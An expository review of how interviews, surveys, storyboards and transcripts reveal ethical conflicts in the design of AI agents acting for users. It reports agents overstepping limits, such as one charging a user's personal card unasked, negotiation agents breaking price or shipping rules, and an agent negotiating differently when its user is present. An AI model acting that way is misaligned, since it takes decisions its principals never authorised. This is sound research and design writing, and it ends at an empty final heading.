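# How user studies and experiments identify the ethical issues that matter in the design of agentic systems

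## Agentic systems, values and value conflicts

An agentic system, or agent, is software that pursues a goal for someone by taking several actions with limited step-by-step instruction. It may send messages, spend money, edit files or negotiate a price. The person it acts for is its principal, and delegation means giving it a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. An agent's actions can lose its principal money or compromise their privacy, and they often affect people who never chose to use it. Researchers in human-computer interaction and behavioural science use interviews, surveys and experiments to find out which ethical issues this raises in practice.

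The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and show that leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. Two studies of "agents" may therefore have tested quite different software. Participants also bring their own ideas of what an agent does. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

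### One invitation, two kinds of software

Suppose that Ben, an old friend, emails Ana to propose dinner on Thursday. If Ana uses a chatbot, she pastes in his email, asks for a reply, and changes a line of the draft. Ben receives nothing until she sends it herself.

Now suppose Ana has an email and calendar agent, which she once told to handle her invitations. The agent reads Ben's message, finds a clinic appointment in her calendar late on Thursday, and picks Friday instead. It replies to Ben and adds the dinner to her calendar before Ana knows he has asked. It has also decided whether the appointment could move, whether an empty Friday in her calendar means she is free, and whether to tell Ben why it chose Friday, none of which Ana had considered.

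Much of the difference between agentic systems and chatbots lies in what the software can act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems on autonomy, the complexity of their goals, the generality of their skills, and efficacy, by which they mean the power to perceive and change an environment. They compare ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot from 2022, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, when it has tools. The chatbot could influence the world only through the person reading its answers. The model with tools could also operate a computer, and it scores one step higher on both efficacy and autonomy.

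Authority to do a task is also different from authority over every choice within it. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent asked to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's saved personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent succeeded by the usual measure, but it treated permission to book as permission to decide who pays. A test that checks only for a valid ticket would not detect this problem.

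### Agent autonomy and user autonomy

Agent autonomy is how far an agent acts without asking. Scales for it are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the engineering scale for self-driving cars. At their level A.0, a system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.2, it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control. At A.3, it does most of the work and needs the principal for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

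Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build their five levels around the role left to the user. Applied to Ben's invitation, they come out roughly like this:

| Level | Ana's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Ana decides how to answer. The agent looks up Thursday or suggests wording, and does nothing until she tells it to. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent finds free evenings while Ana writes the reply. She can take over any part. |
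| L3 | Consultant | The agent runs the exchange, but asks Ana which evenings she likes to keep clear. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent settles on Friday and writes the reply. Ana approves it before it goes out. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent replies and books. Ana can read the log or switch the agent off. |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures what a system is able to do without direction, while Feng and colleagues' scale measures what its developers have designed it to do, which they argue is a decision separate from capability. On the second scale, a very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a program that can only run a calculator has high autonomy if it does so all day unsupervised. The second scale is more useful for user studies because an experimenter can keep the model, tools and task fixed and change only how often the agent consults the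 user.

User autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own affairs. Greater agent autonomy can reduce it or increase it. An agent that fills Ana's evenings according to its own judgment reduces her autonomy, but one that deals with forty routine messages without asking may leave her freer to do what she cares about. An agent that asks about everything can wear her down until she approves without reading, a failure that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. She then has little real say, even though she approves every step.

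Concern about user autonomy dates back about thirty years. In 1996 a workshop titled *User Autonomy* at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, asked participants for good designs and abuses from their own experience. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed judging software agents by user autonomy as well as by familiar standards such as correctness, efficiency and reliability. They also considered when limits on autonomy are justifiable, so they did not claim that more user control is always better.

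### Values, preferences and conflicts

User autonomy is one value among many. The chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines a value as what a person or group of people consider important in life. This definition is deliberately broad, with examples ranging from children and clean air to morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) keeps the idea and adds a focus on ethics and morality.

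A preference is narrower and ranks one option above another in a particular choice. Ana may prefer Friday to Thursday this week and the reverse next week. If she cares about deciding who knows about her health, she will probably still care after both weeks have passed. That concern can also produce opposite preferences, since she may want her sister to hear about the clinic but not want Ben to. The distinction matters for agents that learn from past choices. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, a traveller accepts a more distant airport because it saves at least $100. An agent that stores this trade-off as a standing rule may keep applying it on trips where a short journey to the airport matters more.

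A value conflict arises when a design choice serves one value, or one person's value, but undermines another. If the agent writes to the wrong Ben, that is a malfunction, and everyone concerned wants the same repair. In a value conflict, the agent works as its designers intended, and a change that helps one party or value sets back another. The 2006 chapter has an example close to Ana's: an online calendar that shows people's appointments in detail makes them more accountable to their organisation but makes privacy harder to keep.

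Ana's agent can create a conflict between two things she wants, even if nobody else objects. She wants to avoid handling invitations, and she wants to decide what others learn about her. The agent answers invitations better when it can read more of her calendar and old mail. Its reply to Ben is also more gracious if it gives the reason she can't come, which is a clinic appointment. Ana could have the agent ask her before it mentions her health, which would protect her privacy but give her back some of the work she wanted to avoid. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such tensions as constraints on a design, and seldom as either/or choices. In this case, the agent could reply "Ana can't make Thursday", which is true and polite and discloses little.

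The conflict with Ben is about speed. A reply within seconds suits Ana, but Ben wrote to a friend and may want her to read his message and answer it herself. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) use a distinction from earlier work on care robots between the goal of an activity and the practice it belongs to. Lifting a patient out of bed has the goal of getting the patient safely into a wheelchair, but it is also part of a practice in which carer and patient come to know each other. A robot can achieve the goal without the practice. Similarly, answering an invitation fixes a date, but between friends it is also a small act of friendship, which Ben stands to lose if software replies. A line saying that software wrote the message would spare him a false impression, but it would not give him Ana's attention. He also has no settings to change.

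The company that provides the agent has its own interests. Suppose it earns a commission from a restaurant-booking service, and the agent proposes a restaurant from that service's list. Ana may still get a good dinner, but the provider's interest in the commission has taken priority over her interest in the best choice. Lawyers and other human agents have legal duties that address this problem, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the law's rules on loyalty, disclosure and scope of authority particularly relevant to AI agents.

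Some of these conflicts are harder to discover than others. Ana could describe her worry about the clinic if asked. Ben could describe his too, but researchers who recruit only users of the agent will never interview him. Ana and Ben may never learn of the commission, in which case interviews with them would not reveal it.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is the best-developed method for looking for such conflicts systematically. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and researchers move back and forth among them. The method grew out of the work of Batya Friedman, now at the University of Washington. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace its roots to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer design. Friedman used the name in a magazine article in 1996, and in 1999 she, Kahn and Alan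 Borning set up a laboratory for it in Seattle.

In a conceptual investigation, researchers work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake, and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they study what people think, how people rank competing values, and whether people's actions match what they say. In a technical investigation, they study the technology itself, either to see which values an existing design helps or hinders or to build a new design that supports the chosen values.

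An early project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how these fit together. According to the 2006 chapter, Friedman and her co-workers began with the concept of informed consent and broke it into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then examined how two leading browsers had changed over five years and found that in 1999, as in 1995, a new user's browser accepted every cookie by default without telling the user. Next they redesigned a browser so that a sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, with details one click away. Evaluations during this work showed that people who face constant requests for consent may grow numb to them and accept or refuse by rote. The original analysis had not covered this problem, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its concept of informed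 consent. The same problem arises whenever an agent asks for approval.

For Ana's agent, the conceptual work would include saying what "dealing with a person" means. Ben may want Ana to have written the messages he receives, to have read his messages, or just to know that he wrote. The empirical work would involve asking people in Ben's position which of these they want, and the technical work would involve checking whether the software records which messages Ana has seen.

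Value sensitive design also requires designers to consider people other than the user. The 2006 chapter defines direct stakeholders as those who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as everyone else affected by its use. This definition fits agents poorly, because Ben would count as a direct stakeholder just for reading the agent's output. The 2017 survey defines an indirect stakeholder as someone who is affected by the system but rarely or never uses it. That makes Ben an indirect stakeholder, and designers need to see him as one because the agent affects him though he did not choose it.

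Friedman and colleagues describe a project that studied screens showing people in windowless offices a live view of the plaza outside. The view may have had some physiological benefit for the office workers, but it also threatened the privacy and security of people walking through the plaza, especially women. A study that interviewed only the office workers could have missed this threat and made the screens look like a clear improvement.

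In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) note objections that value sensitive design lacks grounds for declaring certain values binding and that its lists of values lean towards Western, liberal ones. The method does offer techniques for acting on its findings, such as value dams and flows, which sorts design options by how strongly stakeholders object to or welcome them.

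### Too many issues

Possible issues are relatively easy to find. In *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, Chen and Zhu (2019) analysed a tool that maps students' online discussions. They interviewed no one, relying instead on their own knowledge of such classes and an inspection of the software. They identified students and instructors as direct stakeholders, and future classes, technical staff and academic advisers as indirect ones. They also identified several tensions among values such as student autonomy. Any competent team could do the same for Ana's agent in an afternoon.

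The number of possible value conflicts grows quickly. An early list from value sensitive design had twelve values, which make 66 possible pairs for one person, before anyone compares Ana's values with Ben's or the provider's. The 2006 chapter concedes that for some designs every human being is probably an indirect stakeholder of some sort. It sensibly advises giving priority to people whom a system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat, but a designer must already know who these people are to follow that advice. Careful thought beforehand can't settle which conflicts will matter either, since the 2017 survey observes that unanticipated tensions often emerge only after people start using a system.

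A design team can have dozens of plausible ethical issues and time to deal with only a few. It needs to know which of them actually arise when agents act for people, and which deserve the effort. The evidence comes from surveys, people's judgements of scenarios, their use of working agents, their behaviour under incentives, and their accounts of everyday use.

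## Starting from a list of values or from open questions

Researchers can narrow dozens of possible issues to a few by showing people a list of values and asking which matter most, or by describing something an agent did and asking people what they think of it. They can use a ranking to confirm a conflict they already suspected and measure how much people disagree about it, but they will only find conflicts between values on their list. To discover a conflict they had not thought of, they have to ask questions that people can answer in their own words.

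Suppose a researcher gives Ben a list of values, including privacy, fairness and transparency, and asks which of them the reply from Ana's agent put at risk. Ben is bothered that Ana never read his message. Transparency is probably the closest item, so he ticks it, and the design team adds a line saying that software wrote the reply. If the researcher had asked what was wrong with the reply, Ben could have told the team what he wanted.

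### What a fixed list is good for

A fixed list of values lets researchers compare groups. An engineer who never mentions safety in an open interview may think it unimportant, or too obvious to bring up. If engineers choose safety less often than other people given the same list, the difference is much easier to interpret.

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, made such a comparison before today's agents existed. They took principles that recur in published AI ethics guidelines and added performance, because it is central to AI research. Pilot participants had trouble with the words "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". The final list had twelve values: fairness, privacy, sustainability, inclusiveness, safety, social good, dignity, performance, accountability,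 transparency, human autonomy and solidarity.

Each participant picked the five most important values, then rated individual values in particular settings, and finally said which value developers should put first when two conflicted. The settings were a clinic that predicts disease, a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, a company that matches advertisements to viewers, and a streaming service that recommends films. All four use prediction systems, but none of these systems carries out tasks on someone's behalf.

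The researchers surveyed a sample of 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI systems) and 175 AI practitioners. They dropped everyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 516, 607 and 140 people. In the representative sample, 76% put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered similarly. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated the values as less important overall.

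The practitioners gave lower ratings partly because their sample contained fewer women and black respondents, who rated most values higher than other people did. This accounts for about 15% of the gap between the practitioners and the representative sample. Political leaning accounts for about 27% of the difference in their views of fairness, since 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not represent their profession well.

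A list can also remind people of a value they would not think of themselves. Someone who books flights through an agent may never mention emissions unless a researcher brings them up. Friedman and Hendry give a moral reason for not relying on what people volunteer. They argue that values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them, so slavery is unacceptable even in a group that believes in it and practises it. Researchers who recorded only the values that slaveholders offered would miss the most important one. Friedman and Hendry accept that the same value can take quite different forms in different cultures and periods. A researcher can therefore use a list to decide which subjects to raise and still leave the answers open.

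### Five conflicts out of sixty-six

The 2022 survey covered single values much more broadly than conflicts between them. Jakesch and colleagues searched the literature for discussions of trade-offs and found them for only five of the 66 possible pairs, so they asked about those five: privacy against performance, fairness against privacy, fairness against performance, safety against transparency, and autonomy against safety.

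All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. The representative sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Participants favoured performance for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness for the bank and the advertiser. These results are useful, but they cover five trade-offs that other researchers had already written about. The survey had no questions on the other 61 pairs of listed values, or on any value missing from the list.

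The definitions limited the answers too. Participants read that a fair system "treats all people equally", so someone who thinks fairness sometimes calls for unequal treatment could say so only in an optional comment. The definition of safety covered physical, emotional and psychological harm, and this breadth may partly explain its popularity. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how different groups understood the values or which other values people would have added. They recommend interviews and focus groups alongside surveys like theirs.

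*Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn, 2024) recounts that critics of value sensitive design also want researchers to discover values through empirical work and to give participants a stronger voice in the results. The case for this rests on how people come to hold values. Ben learned what he expects of a friend from years of writing to friends and hearing back, not from a set of definitions, and he may be able to express it only by talking about a particular message.

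### Eleven practitioners and a sales agent

Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, used open questions to study how people in the industry reason about agents. They interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell agents, for half an hour each, about three invented business dilemmas. They wrote the dilemmas so that the twelve values of the 2022 survey would conflict, and expected the choices to show which values each participant favoured. Each dilemma starts mildly and gets worse. There are ten steps in all, and at each one the interviewer asks for a decision and the reasons for it.

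In the first dilemma, a company instructs its sales agent to make as many sales as possible each quarter. The company later complains to the agent's provider that all its sellers are earning the maximum bonus, because the agent seems to have found a way to exploit the system. The interviewer asks what the participant would recommend. At this point, the problem might just be a badly designed bonus scheme.

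In the next step, the participant learns that the agent exaggerates, pushes people to decide quickly, follows up often and disparages competitors. None of this is illegal or fraudulent, but complaints have risen sharply and the company is losing customers. The participant then learns that the agent's tactics are much like those of the more effective human sellers. A colleague argues that each company is best placed to choose among legal tactics, and suggests a dial to adjust the sales pressure. The interviewer asks where the provider should set a limit, if anywhere, and whether an agent should meet a higher standard than a human seller.

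An interviewer who adds facts one at a time can see which one changes a person's mind. Someone who accepts the pressure until they learn that customers are starting to leave is reasoning differently from someone who objects immediately, even if both end up recommending gentler tactics. If asked only a single question about performance and dignity, both would give the same answer.

In the second dilemma, an agent assigns jobs to field workers. Some companies use its recommendations in setting bonuses and performance ratings, and it turns out to favour men, younger workers and people without children. In the third, a procurement agent has begun to take suppliers' emissions into account, and a customer who does not know this mistakes the extra costs and delays for a bug.

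Most participants rarely reasoned from the twelve values. They talked about the law, company policy and normal business practice. Roberts and Zarrin sorted their reasoning into customer-centred, design-centred and ethics-centred. In customer-centred reasoning, participants held the provider responsible for supplying a lawful, trustworthy tool and the customer responsible for its use. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" In design-centred reasoning, they looked for safeguards, such as an agent that notices when its strategy is going badly or a human who makes the final decision. In ethics-centred reasoning, they appealed to moral responsibility beyond law and policy. One product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

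Most people largely stuck to one approach. The same product manager gave ethics-centred answers at eight of the ten steps. Another, usually customer-centred, product manager made an openly ethical argument about the standard for sales agents, but only because it also suited the long-term interests of customers and the company.

These habits could lead teams to design different products. A team of customer-centred engineers might well build the dial and let each company choose the setting, while an ethics-centred team might refuse to offer the top settings to anyone. A manager who asked both teams to rate the importance of dignity could get the same high score from each and not realise that they disagreed.

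### How much the interviews establish

The interviewer followed a script and told participants before the first dilemma that the scenarios touched on twelve values associated with responsible AI. Most participants hardly used those values even after this hint, which makes the result more convincing.

The study's questions and coding may also understate how much participants relied on the twelve listed values. Many of the questions were about what the participant's own company should do, which invites talk of customers and policy. The listed values also overlap with the new categories. If a participant says that customers are better placed to decide, one researcher could code that as business reasoning and another as respect for autonomy, which the list defines partly as giving people choices. Roberts and Zarrin count user autonomy as a customer-centred justification rather than under the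 listed value.

The study reports no test of whether a second person would code the interviews the same way, but suggests such a check for future work. Its treatment of one engineering manager shows why a check is needed. The study quotes this manager as an example of design-centred reasoning, then later describes the same person as having remained customer-focused. Both could be true, since people can reason differently at different steps, but with 11 participants, a handful of such coding decisions could change the overall pattern. I am fairly confident that practitioners often justify decisions about agents without the vocabulary of ethics guidelines, but much less confident that there are exactly three ways of doing so.

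Even these open questions excluded some issues. The interviewer asked participants to assume that everyone had given the legally required consent and that the people who set up the agent fully understood how it would work, which ruled out problems caused by a user misjudging the agent. The choice of participants also limited which issues could come up. The people whom the sales agent pressures are indirect stakeholders, and they appear in the script only as complaints and lost customers.

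Collecting comments from the public brings in more people, but represents some groups better than others. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives its categories of AI harm from Reddit comments. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the categories probably under-represent harms to older people, women and people who do not speak English. The researchers add that their work in AI safety drew them towards harms that designers could address, and that other specialists might have emphasised different ones.

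*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* raises a more basic objection to asking people about their values, with or without a list. It challenges the idea that values are inner preferences that researchers can collect in interviews. It applies discursive psychology, the study of what people do by talking, to designers' answers about values in their work. A designer who tells an interviewer that privacy guides every decision may be defending a past project or presenting herself as a responsible professional. Asking about a specific decision does not remove this problem, but it gives the researcher something to check the answer against.

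### One value at a time

Some design exercises ask each person to work from a single value. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, asked 18 designers to invent a future AI tool for their own profession. Each designer picked one value from a list of ten and had 20 minutes to sketch an idea around it, thinking aloud and using AI tools such as ChatGPT for suggestions. A 45-minute interview followed.

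Designers most often chose efficiency, which was not among the twelve values in the 2022 survey. Safety, the American public's top value in that survey, was not on the designers' list of ten. The two lists, which researchers drew up for different purposes, share only accountability, autonomy, privacy and sustainability. Anyone who compared only the top values would conclude that designers care about efficiency and the public about safety, but neither group could choose the other's top value.

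Several of the finished sketches contain conflicts that their designers did not address. One designer chose sustainability and drew a system that assesses products' environmental impact in real time. Such a system would typically need continuous data collection and retraining, and the sketch does not address the computing power these use. Another chose autonomy and drew a tool that automatically checks design work against an organisation's standards, with no visible way to override it. A third started from efficiency and had AI move work between devices, with no point where a person could check it.

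Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues think the single value helped designers concentrate but may have hidden its conflicts with other values. They had no comparison group that worked from several values or none. Twenty minutes is also short, so the designers might have missed the same conflicts under any instructions.

The designers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what success would look like. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to turn their chosen value into concrete ideas. Yet one of them sensed, before being able to explain why, that the AI's suggestions gave users the appearance of choice without real agency. This is a reason to ask people what troubles them about a particular thing an agent did before asking which values they hold.

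### Prompts from moral philosophy and from language models

Ethical theories can prompt people without giving them a list of answers. Ana might be asked to consider what happens to her friendships if everyone lets software reply, which is a question about consequences, or what sort of friend she becomes if she does, which is a question about character. Kathrin Bednar studied similar prompts in a doctoral dissertation by having participants analyse technologies from different ethical perspectives. The perspectives encouraged creative thinking about values and helped to identify harms that widespread use of a product could cause to stakeholders.

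Participants nevertheless stayed optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored their own written arguments against it. Bednar takes this as a sign of pro-innovation bias. A team that measured success by the number of issues it raised would not notice this bias, because its notes would list all the harms.

Language models can produce issues faster than any workshop, but people may stop searching too early once they see a plausible suggestion. In the study of 18 designers, 13 accepted AI suggestions prematurely during the early stages, partly because the suggestions sounded technically authoritative and seemed to fit the chosen value. One later said this had given them a false sense of having explored the possibilities thoroughly. In *Privy* (2025), practitioners who used a language model to look for privacy risks in product ideas had similar worries, although the model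 improved the quality of their assessments. One of them wrote down ideas before looking at the model's to avoid bias.

Simulated interviewees have a related weakness. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), people practised interviewing a language model that played the participant. They often found its answers plausible but unsurprising, and nine of the 21 worried that the simulation made interviewing too easy or unrealistic. One said that the answers "covered everything" and left hardly any follow-up questions to ask, whereas real people reveal things "bit by bit". A simulation may help a researcher fix a confusing question, but it is a poor substitute for interviewing Ben, who might first say that the reply was fine and complain only when the researcher asks again.

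### Open questions first, then a list

Researchers can use both methods in turn. Leimstädtner and colleagues began with workshops in which patients discussed what mattered to them about sharing their medical data for research. They used the results to design a consent screen that prompts people to reflect on their values before they decide. In an online experiment, they found that the design increased value congruence, which is how well a person's decision matches their own values. After adapting the screen with specialists, they evaluated it with inpatients at a German university hospital.

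A team working on Ana's agent could proceed in the same order. It could first interview people who have received messages from agents, which might bring out Ben's wish for Ana to read what he wrote. It could then include that wish in a survey, in the recipients' own words, alongside privacy and a quick reply. The answers would show how many recipients share the wish and how long they would wait for a reply from Ana herself.

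## Transcripts, storyboards and simulated agents

Ben can say what was wrong with a reply from Ana's agent because he has received one. Most people have never had software haggle with a stranger for them or lock their front door, so a general question about this gives them little to react to. If a researcher asks whether an agent should respect its user's limits, almost everyone will say yes. People are more likely to disagree, and to say why, when they see an agent overstep a particular limit. Researchers can show them this in a transcript or a storyboard, or have a hidden person play the agent, before anyone sells a product that behaves that way.

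### Six ways to mishandle a sale

An early study of this kind, from 2024, concerned the sale of a used Nikon camera. The researchers wrote instructions for a seller agent and a buyer agent and had the two negotiate more than 30 times. The instructions set price limits and shipping rules, told the agent to disclose that it was an agent, and allowed it to call in the person it acted for. Six kinds of failure kept turning up:

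- The agent stayed within its limits but negotiated badly.
- It agreed to a price just below the minimum.
- It invented a procedure, such as a phone call with the buyer, or agreed to ship the camera although its rules required a meeting in person.
- It did something its rules neither allowed nor forbade, such as dealing with a professional negotiator whom the buyer had brought in.
- It stopped replying when the buyer disclosed that it was an agent too.
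- It opened a side channel to ask its user what to do next.

Ten people who worked for a US technology company then thought aloud while reading a transcript of each failure, imagining that the seller agent was theirs. All of them had bought or sold something online and been unhappy with how it went.

Participants disagreed about the sale just below the minimum price. One called it "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while another was satisfied because negotiation is "more malleable". Both would probably have said in a survey that an agent should keep to its user's minimum price. A third participant did not mind that the agent had gone beyond its rules by agreeing to a phone call, but wanted it to ask first. This participant hated phone calls and was partly glad that the agent had taken this one.

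All ten said they would find it hard to imagine such situations in advance. This is a problem for anyone who instructs an agent, and for researchers who rely on interviews without examples. The transcripts provided the situations, and the researchers drew six "dimensions of alignment" from the discussion, meaning matters that a user and an agent need to agree on.

| Dimension | What needs settling | Example from the interviews |
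|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which facts the agent needs before it starts | Scratches on the camera, or whether the meeting place is near the subway |
| Autonomy and agency | Where the limits are, and what to do near them | An offer slightly below the minimum |
| Operation and training | Which strategy to follow, and with what skills | Lowering the price slowly if the seller is in no hurry |
| Reputation | How the agent's conduct reflects on its user | Rudeness, or a deal that the user has to back out of |
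| Ethics | How to treat the other people involved | Whether to disclose that the seller is a bot |
| Engagement | When and how the agent should consult its user | Every conversation when selling a house, few when selling a camera |

Most of the participants worried about their reputation. One, who had sold a camera online, feared that the agent would lose her money, damage her ratings and make her "look stupid". Reputation was not among the twelve values in the 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which were drawn from AI ethics guidelines. The omission is understandable, since a bank's prediction system does not send messages in its user's name as a selling agent does.

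Most participants thought that the agent should tell buyers it was a bot. Two worried that buyers who knew would look for weaknesses to exploit. One of these two saw nothing wrong with not telling buyers if everyone gained in efficiency, and pointed out that banks use bots too. Several participants also feared that a buyer could trick the agent into revealing a phone number or an address. The disagreement therefore involved privacy as well as honesty and profit, because telling buyers about the bot could put the seller's personal information at risk.

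The participant who opposed disclosure also said that using a bot with a human buyer may suggest to the buyer that the seller's time is worth more than theirs. If the agent conceals what it is, the buyer doesn't get that impression, but still spends an evening negotiating while the seller spends no time on it. Ben's complaint about Ana's reply is similar, but this participant was imagining the seller's side. The buyers in the transcripts were all software, and nobody interviewed a human buyer.

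The choice of transcripts shaped these results. Participants saw only agents that had gone wrong, which probably made them want more oversight than they would have after seeing successful sales. The researchers also classed the sixth pattern, in which the agent consults its user, as a failure, although some participants wanted to be consulted. The transcripts could contain only the mistakes that agents made at the time, so a team repeating the camera study today would need new ones. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of how a user's presence changes the way an agent negotiates, identifies misaligned behaviour that could harm users if it appeared in deployed systems.

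### Speed dating with storyboards

Transcripts require an agent that can at least attempt the job. For behavior that nobody has built yet, researchers can draw a storyboard, a few captioned pictures telling a short story. In a method called speed dating, participants discuss a series of storyboards for a few minutes each, so they consider many possible futures instead of assessing one in depth. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* to find out what help older adults and their families would accept from an agent, and whether this changes as memory declines.

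The researchers first brainstormed scenarios along four dimensions: how much the agent does on its own, whom the older person lives with and can rely on, how healthy and independent that person is, and the everyday activity, such as cooking, transport or managing money. From a large set, they kept scenarios that covered these dimensions well and would be familiar to participants. For each storyboard, they then wrote a lead question about the underlying need. For a storyboard about unpaid bills, for example, they might ask whether an agent should have access to bank accounts and make payments.

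The researchers tested the storyboards on pilot participants and made two changes. Healthy older adults could not relate to characters with memory problems, so the researchers made a second set in which every character was healthy. Older adults with memory problems disliked technology called "AI" or an "agent" but were more open to the same stories about a "bot", so the researchers switched to "bot". The second change shows that a single noun can alter how people judge the same conduct, which is a risk for every study of this kind.

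In each session, a researcher read a storyboard aloud, asked the lead question and then follow-up questions, and chose the next storyboard based on how the conversation was going. Sessions lasted about an hour. The participants were 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and the relative who cared for them. The researchers recruited most participants through senior centres in low-income areas.

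Two of the storyboards show how the method isolates a conflict between safety and independence. In one, Pat, who has memory problems, insists on driving to the doctor. Her son mentions that she recently stopped at a green light, and she replies that it happened only once. The bot then says that she also veered onto the shoulder and almost missed a stop sign last week. In the other, Felix has wandered off several times. While his wife Veronica is out buying groceries, he walks towards the front door, and the bot locks it and sends her a message. The bot in the car only gives Pat information, which she can ignore, whereas the bot in the house stops Felix from leaving.

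### Who controls the agent, and whom it tells

Participants disagreed most clearly about who should control the agent. Healthy older adults wanted it to do what they told it. Caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened. Several people with memory problems wanted an agent that would speak up for them when they no longer could, which the researchers had not expected. One woman suggested naming the agent in her legal paperwork, alongside her end-of-life wishes. An agent that serves as her advocate cannot also defer to her caregiver whenever she and the caregiver disagree.

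Participants also disagreed about what the bot should keep secret. One woman with memory problems worried that it could "rat you out" to her children about her driving. A man in the same group said his children would need to know if he often made mistakes with money. Caregivers wanted to decide for themselves who learned of a relative's decline, and wanted the bot to hide it from friends and the wider family.

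Caregivers also needed information that they feared would overwhelm them. One said that alerts about her husband would only cause her stress, but she did not want him to hurt himself or anyone else on the road. She called this a "catch-22". Fewer alerts would reduce her stress but put other people at greater risk. Other drivers, who are indirect stakeholders, took no part in the study.

The kind of agent people would accept varied with their health. Healthy participants wanted an agent that stayed in the background, and many did not want one yet. Some feared that accepting help with memory would make them more likely to develop dementia. Participants with memory problems wanted a visible agent that took part in family decisions. They also wanted it to know them well, but that would require letting it learn their habits while they were still healthy and saw no need for it. Earlier adoption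 would mean collecting years of data from people who may never need the help.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the boundaries of acceptable help shift as people decline. Their evidence is indirect because they compared two groups of different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a decline. The groups also saw different sets of characters in the storyboards, which could explain some of the difference. And the groups overlapped, since seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems on a questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the groups might explain the results, and that reactions to a storyboard may not match how people would treat a real agent.

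### Neutral stories and deliberate breaches

The questions about secrets and loyalty go back to work on voice assistants. For *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, Luria, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed 19 storyboards to 18 families (54 people) in their homes. Each family included a parent and a child aged 12 or older. The storyboards covered eight topics, including whether an agent should take sides in a quarrel and whether it may avoid telling one person the truth for another's benefit.

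Many participants could not settle these dilemmas. One disliked the idea of an agent keeping secrets, but also disliked the idea of it hurting somebody by revealing them. The discussion often turned to who the agent answers to. One child reasoned that your own agent should be loyal to you, but could not say who an agent shared by the whole family should be loyal to. Many parents thought that having access to their children's information was invasive, yet admitted that they would look if they could. One teenager was sure that their mother would.

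Almost everyone agreed that the agent should alert parents in an emergency, but they disagreed about what counted as one. One parent wanted to know only about threats to life, and another wanted to hear about "an orange flag". As with the camera's minimum price, people accepted the same rule but interpreted it differently.

Luria and colleagues revised their storyboards until the agent's conduct looked neither obviously good nor obviously bad. In earlier speed dating studies, researchers had deliberately crossed a boundary to confirm that people would object. Neutral stories suited Luria and colleagues' purpose because family members who all condemn the same act have little to discuss. A deliberate breach, like those in the camera transcripts, is more useful when researchers do not know whether people have a limit at all. However, participants who see only breaches cannot show how much they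 would have liked an agent that behaved well.

The families were also told to set aside their worries about the companies behind the assistants. This kept the conversation on relations within the home, but it left out conflicts between a family and its provider, such as the commission in Ana's case. Some participants brought up the companies anyway. The group setting was another limit because teenagers had to discuss parental access in front of their parents, although the teenagers often contradicted them.

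### A hidden person plays the agent

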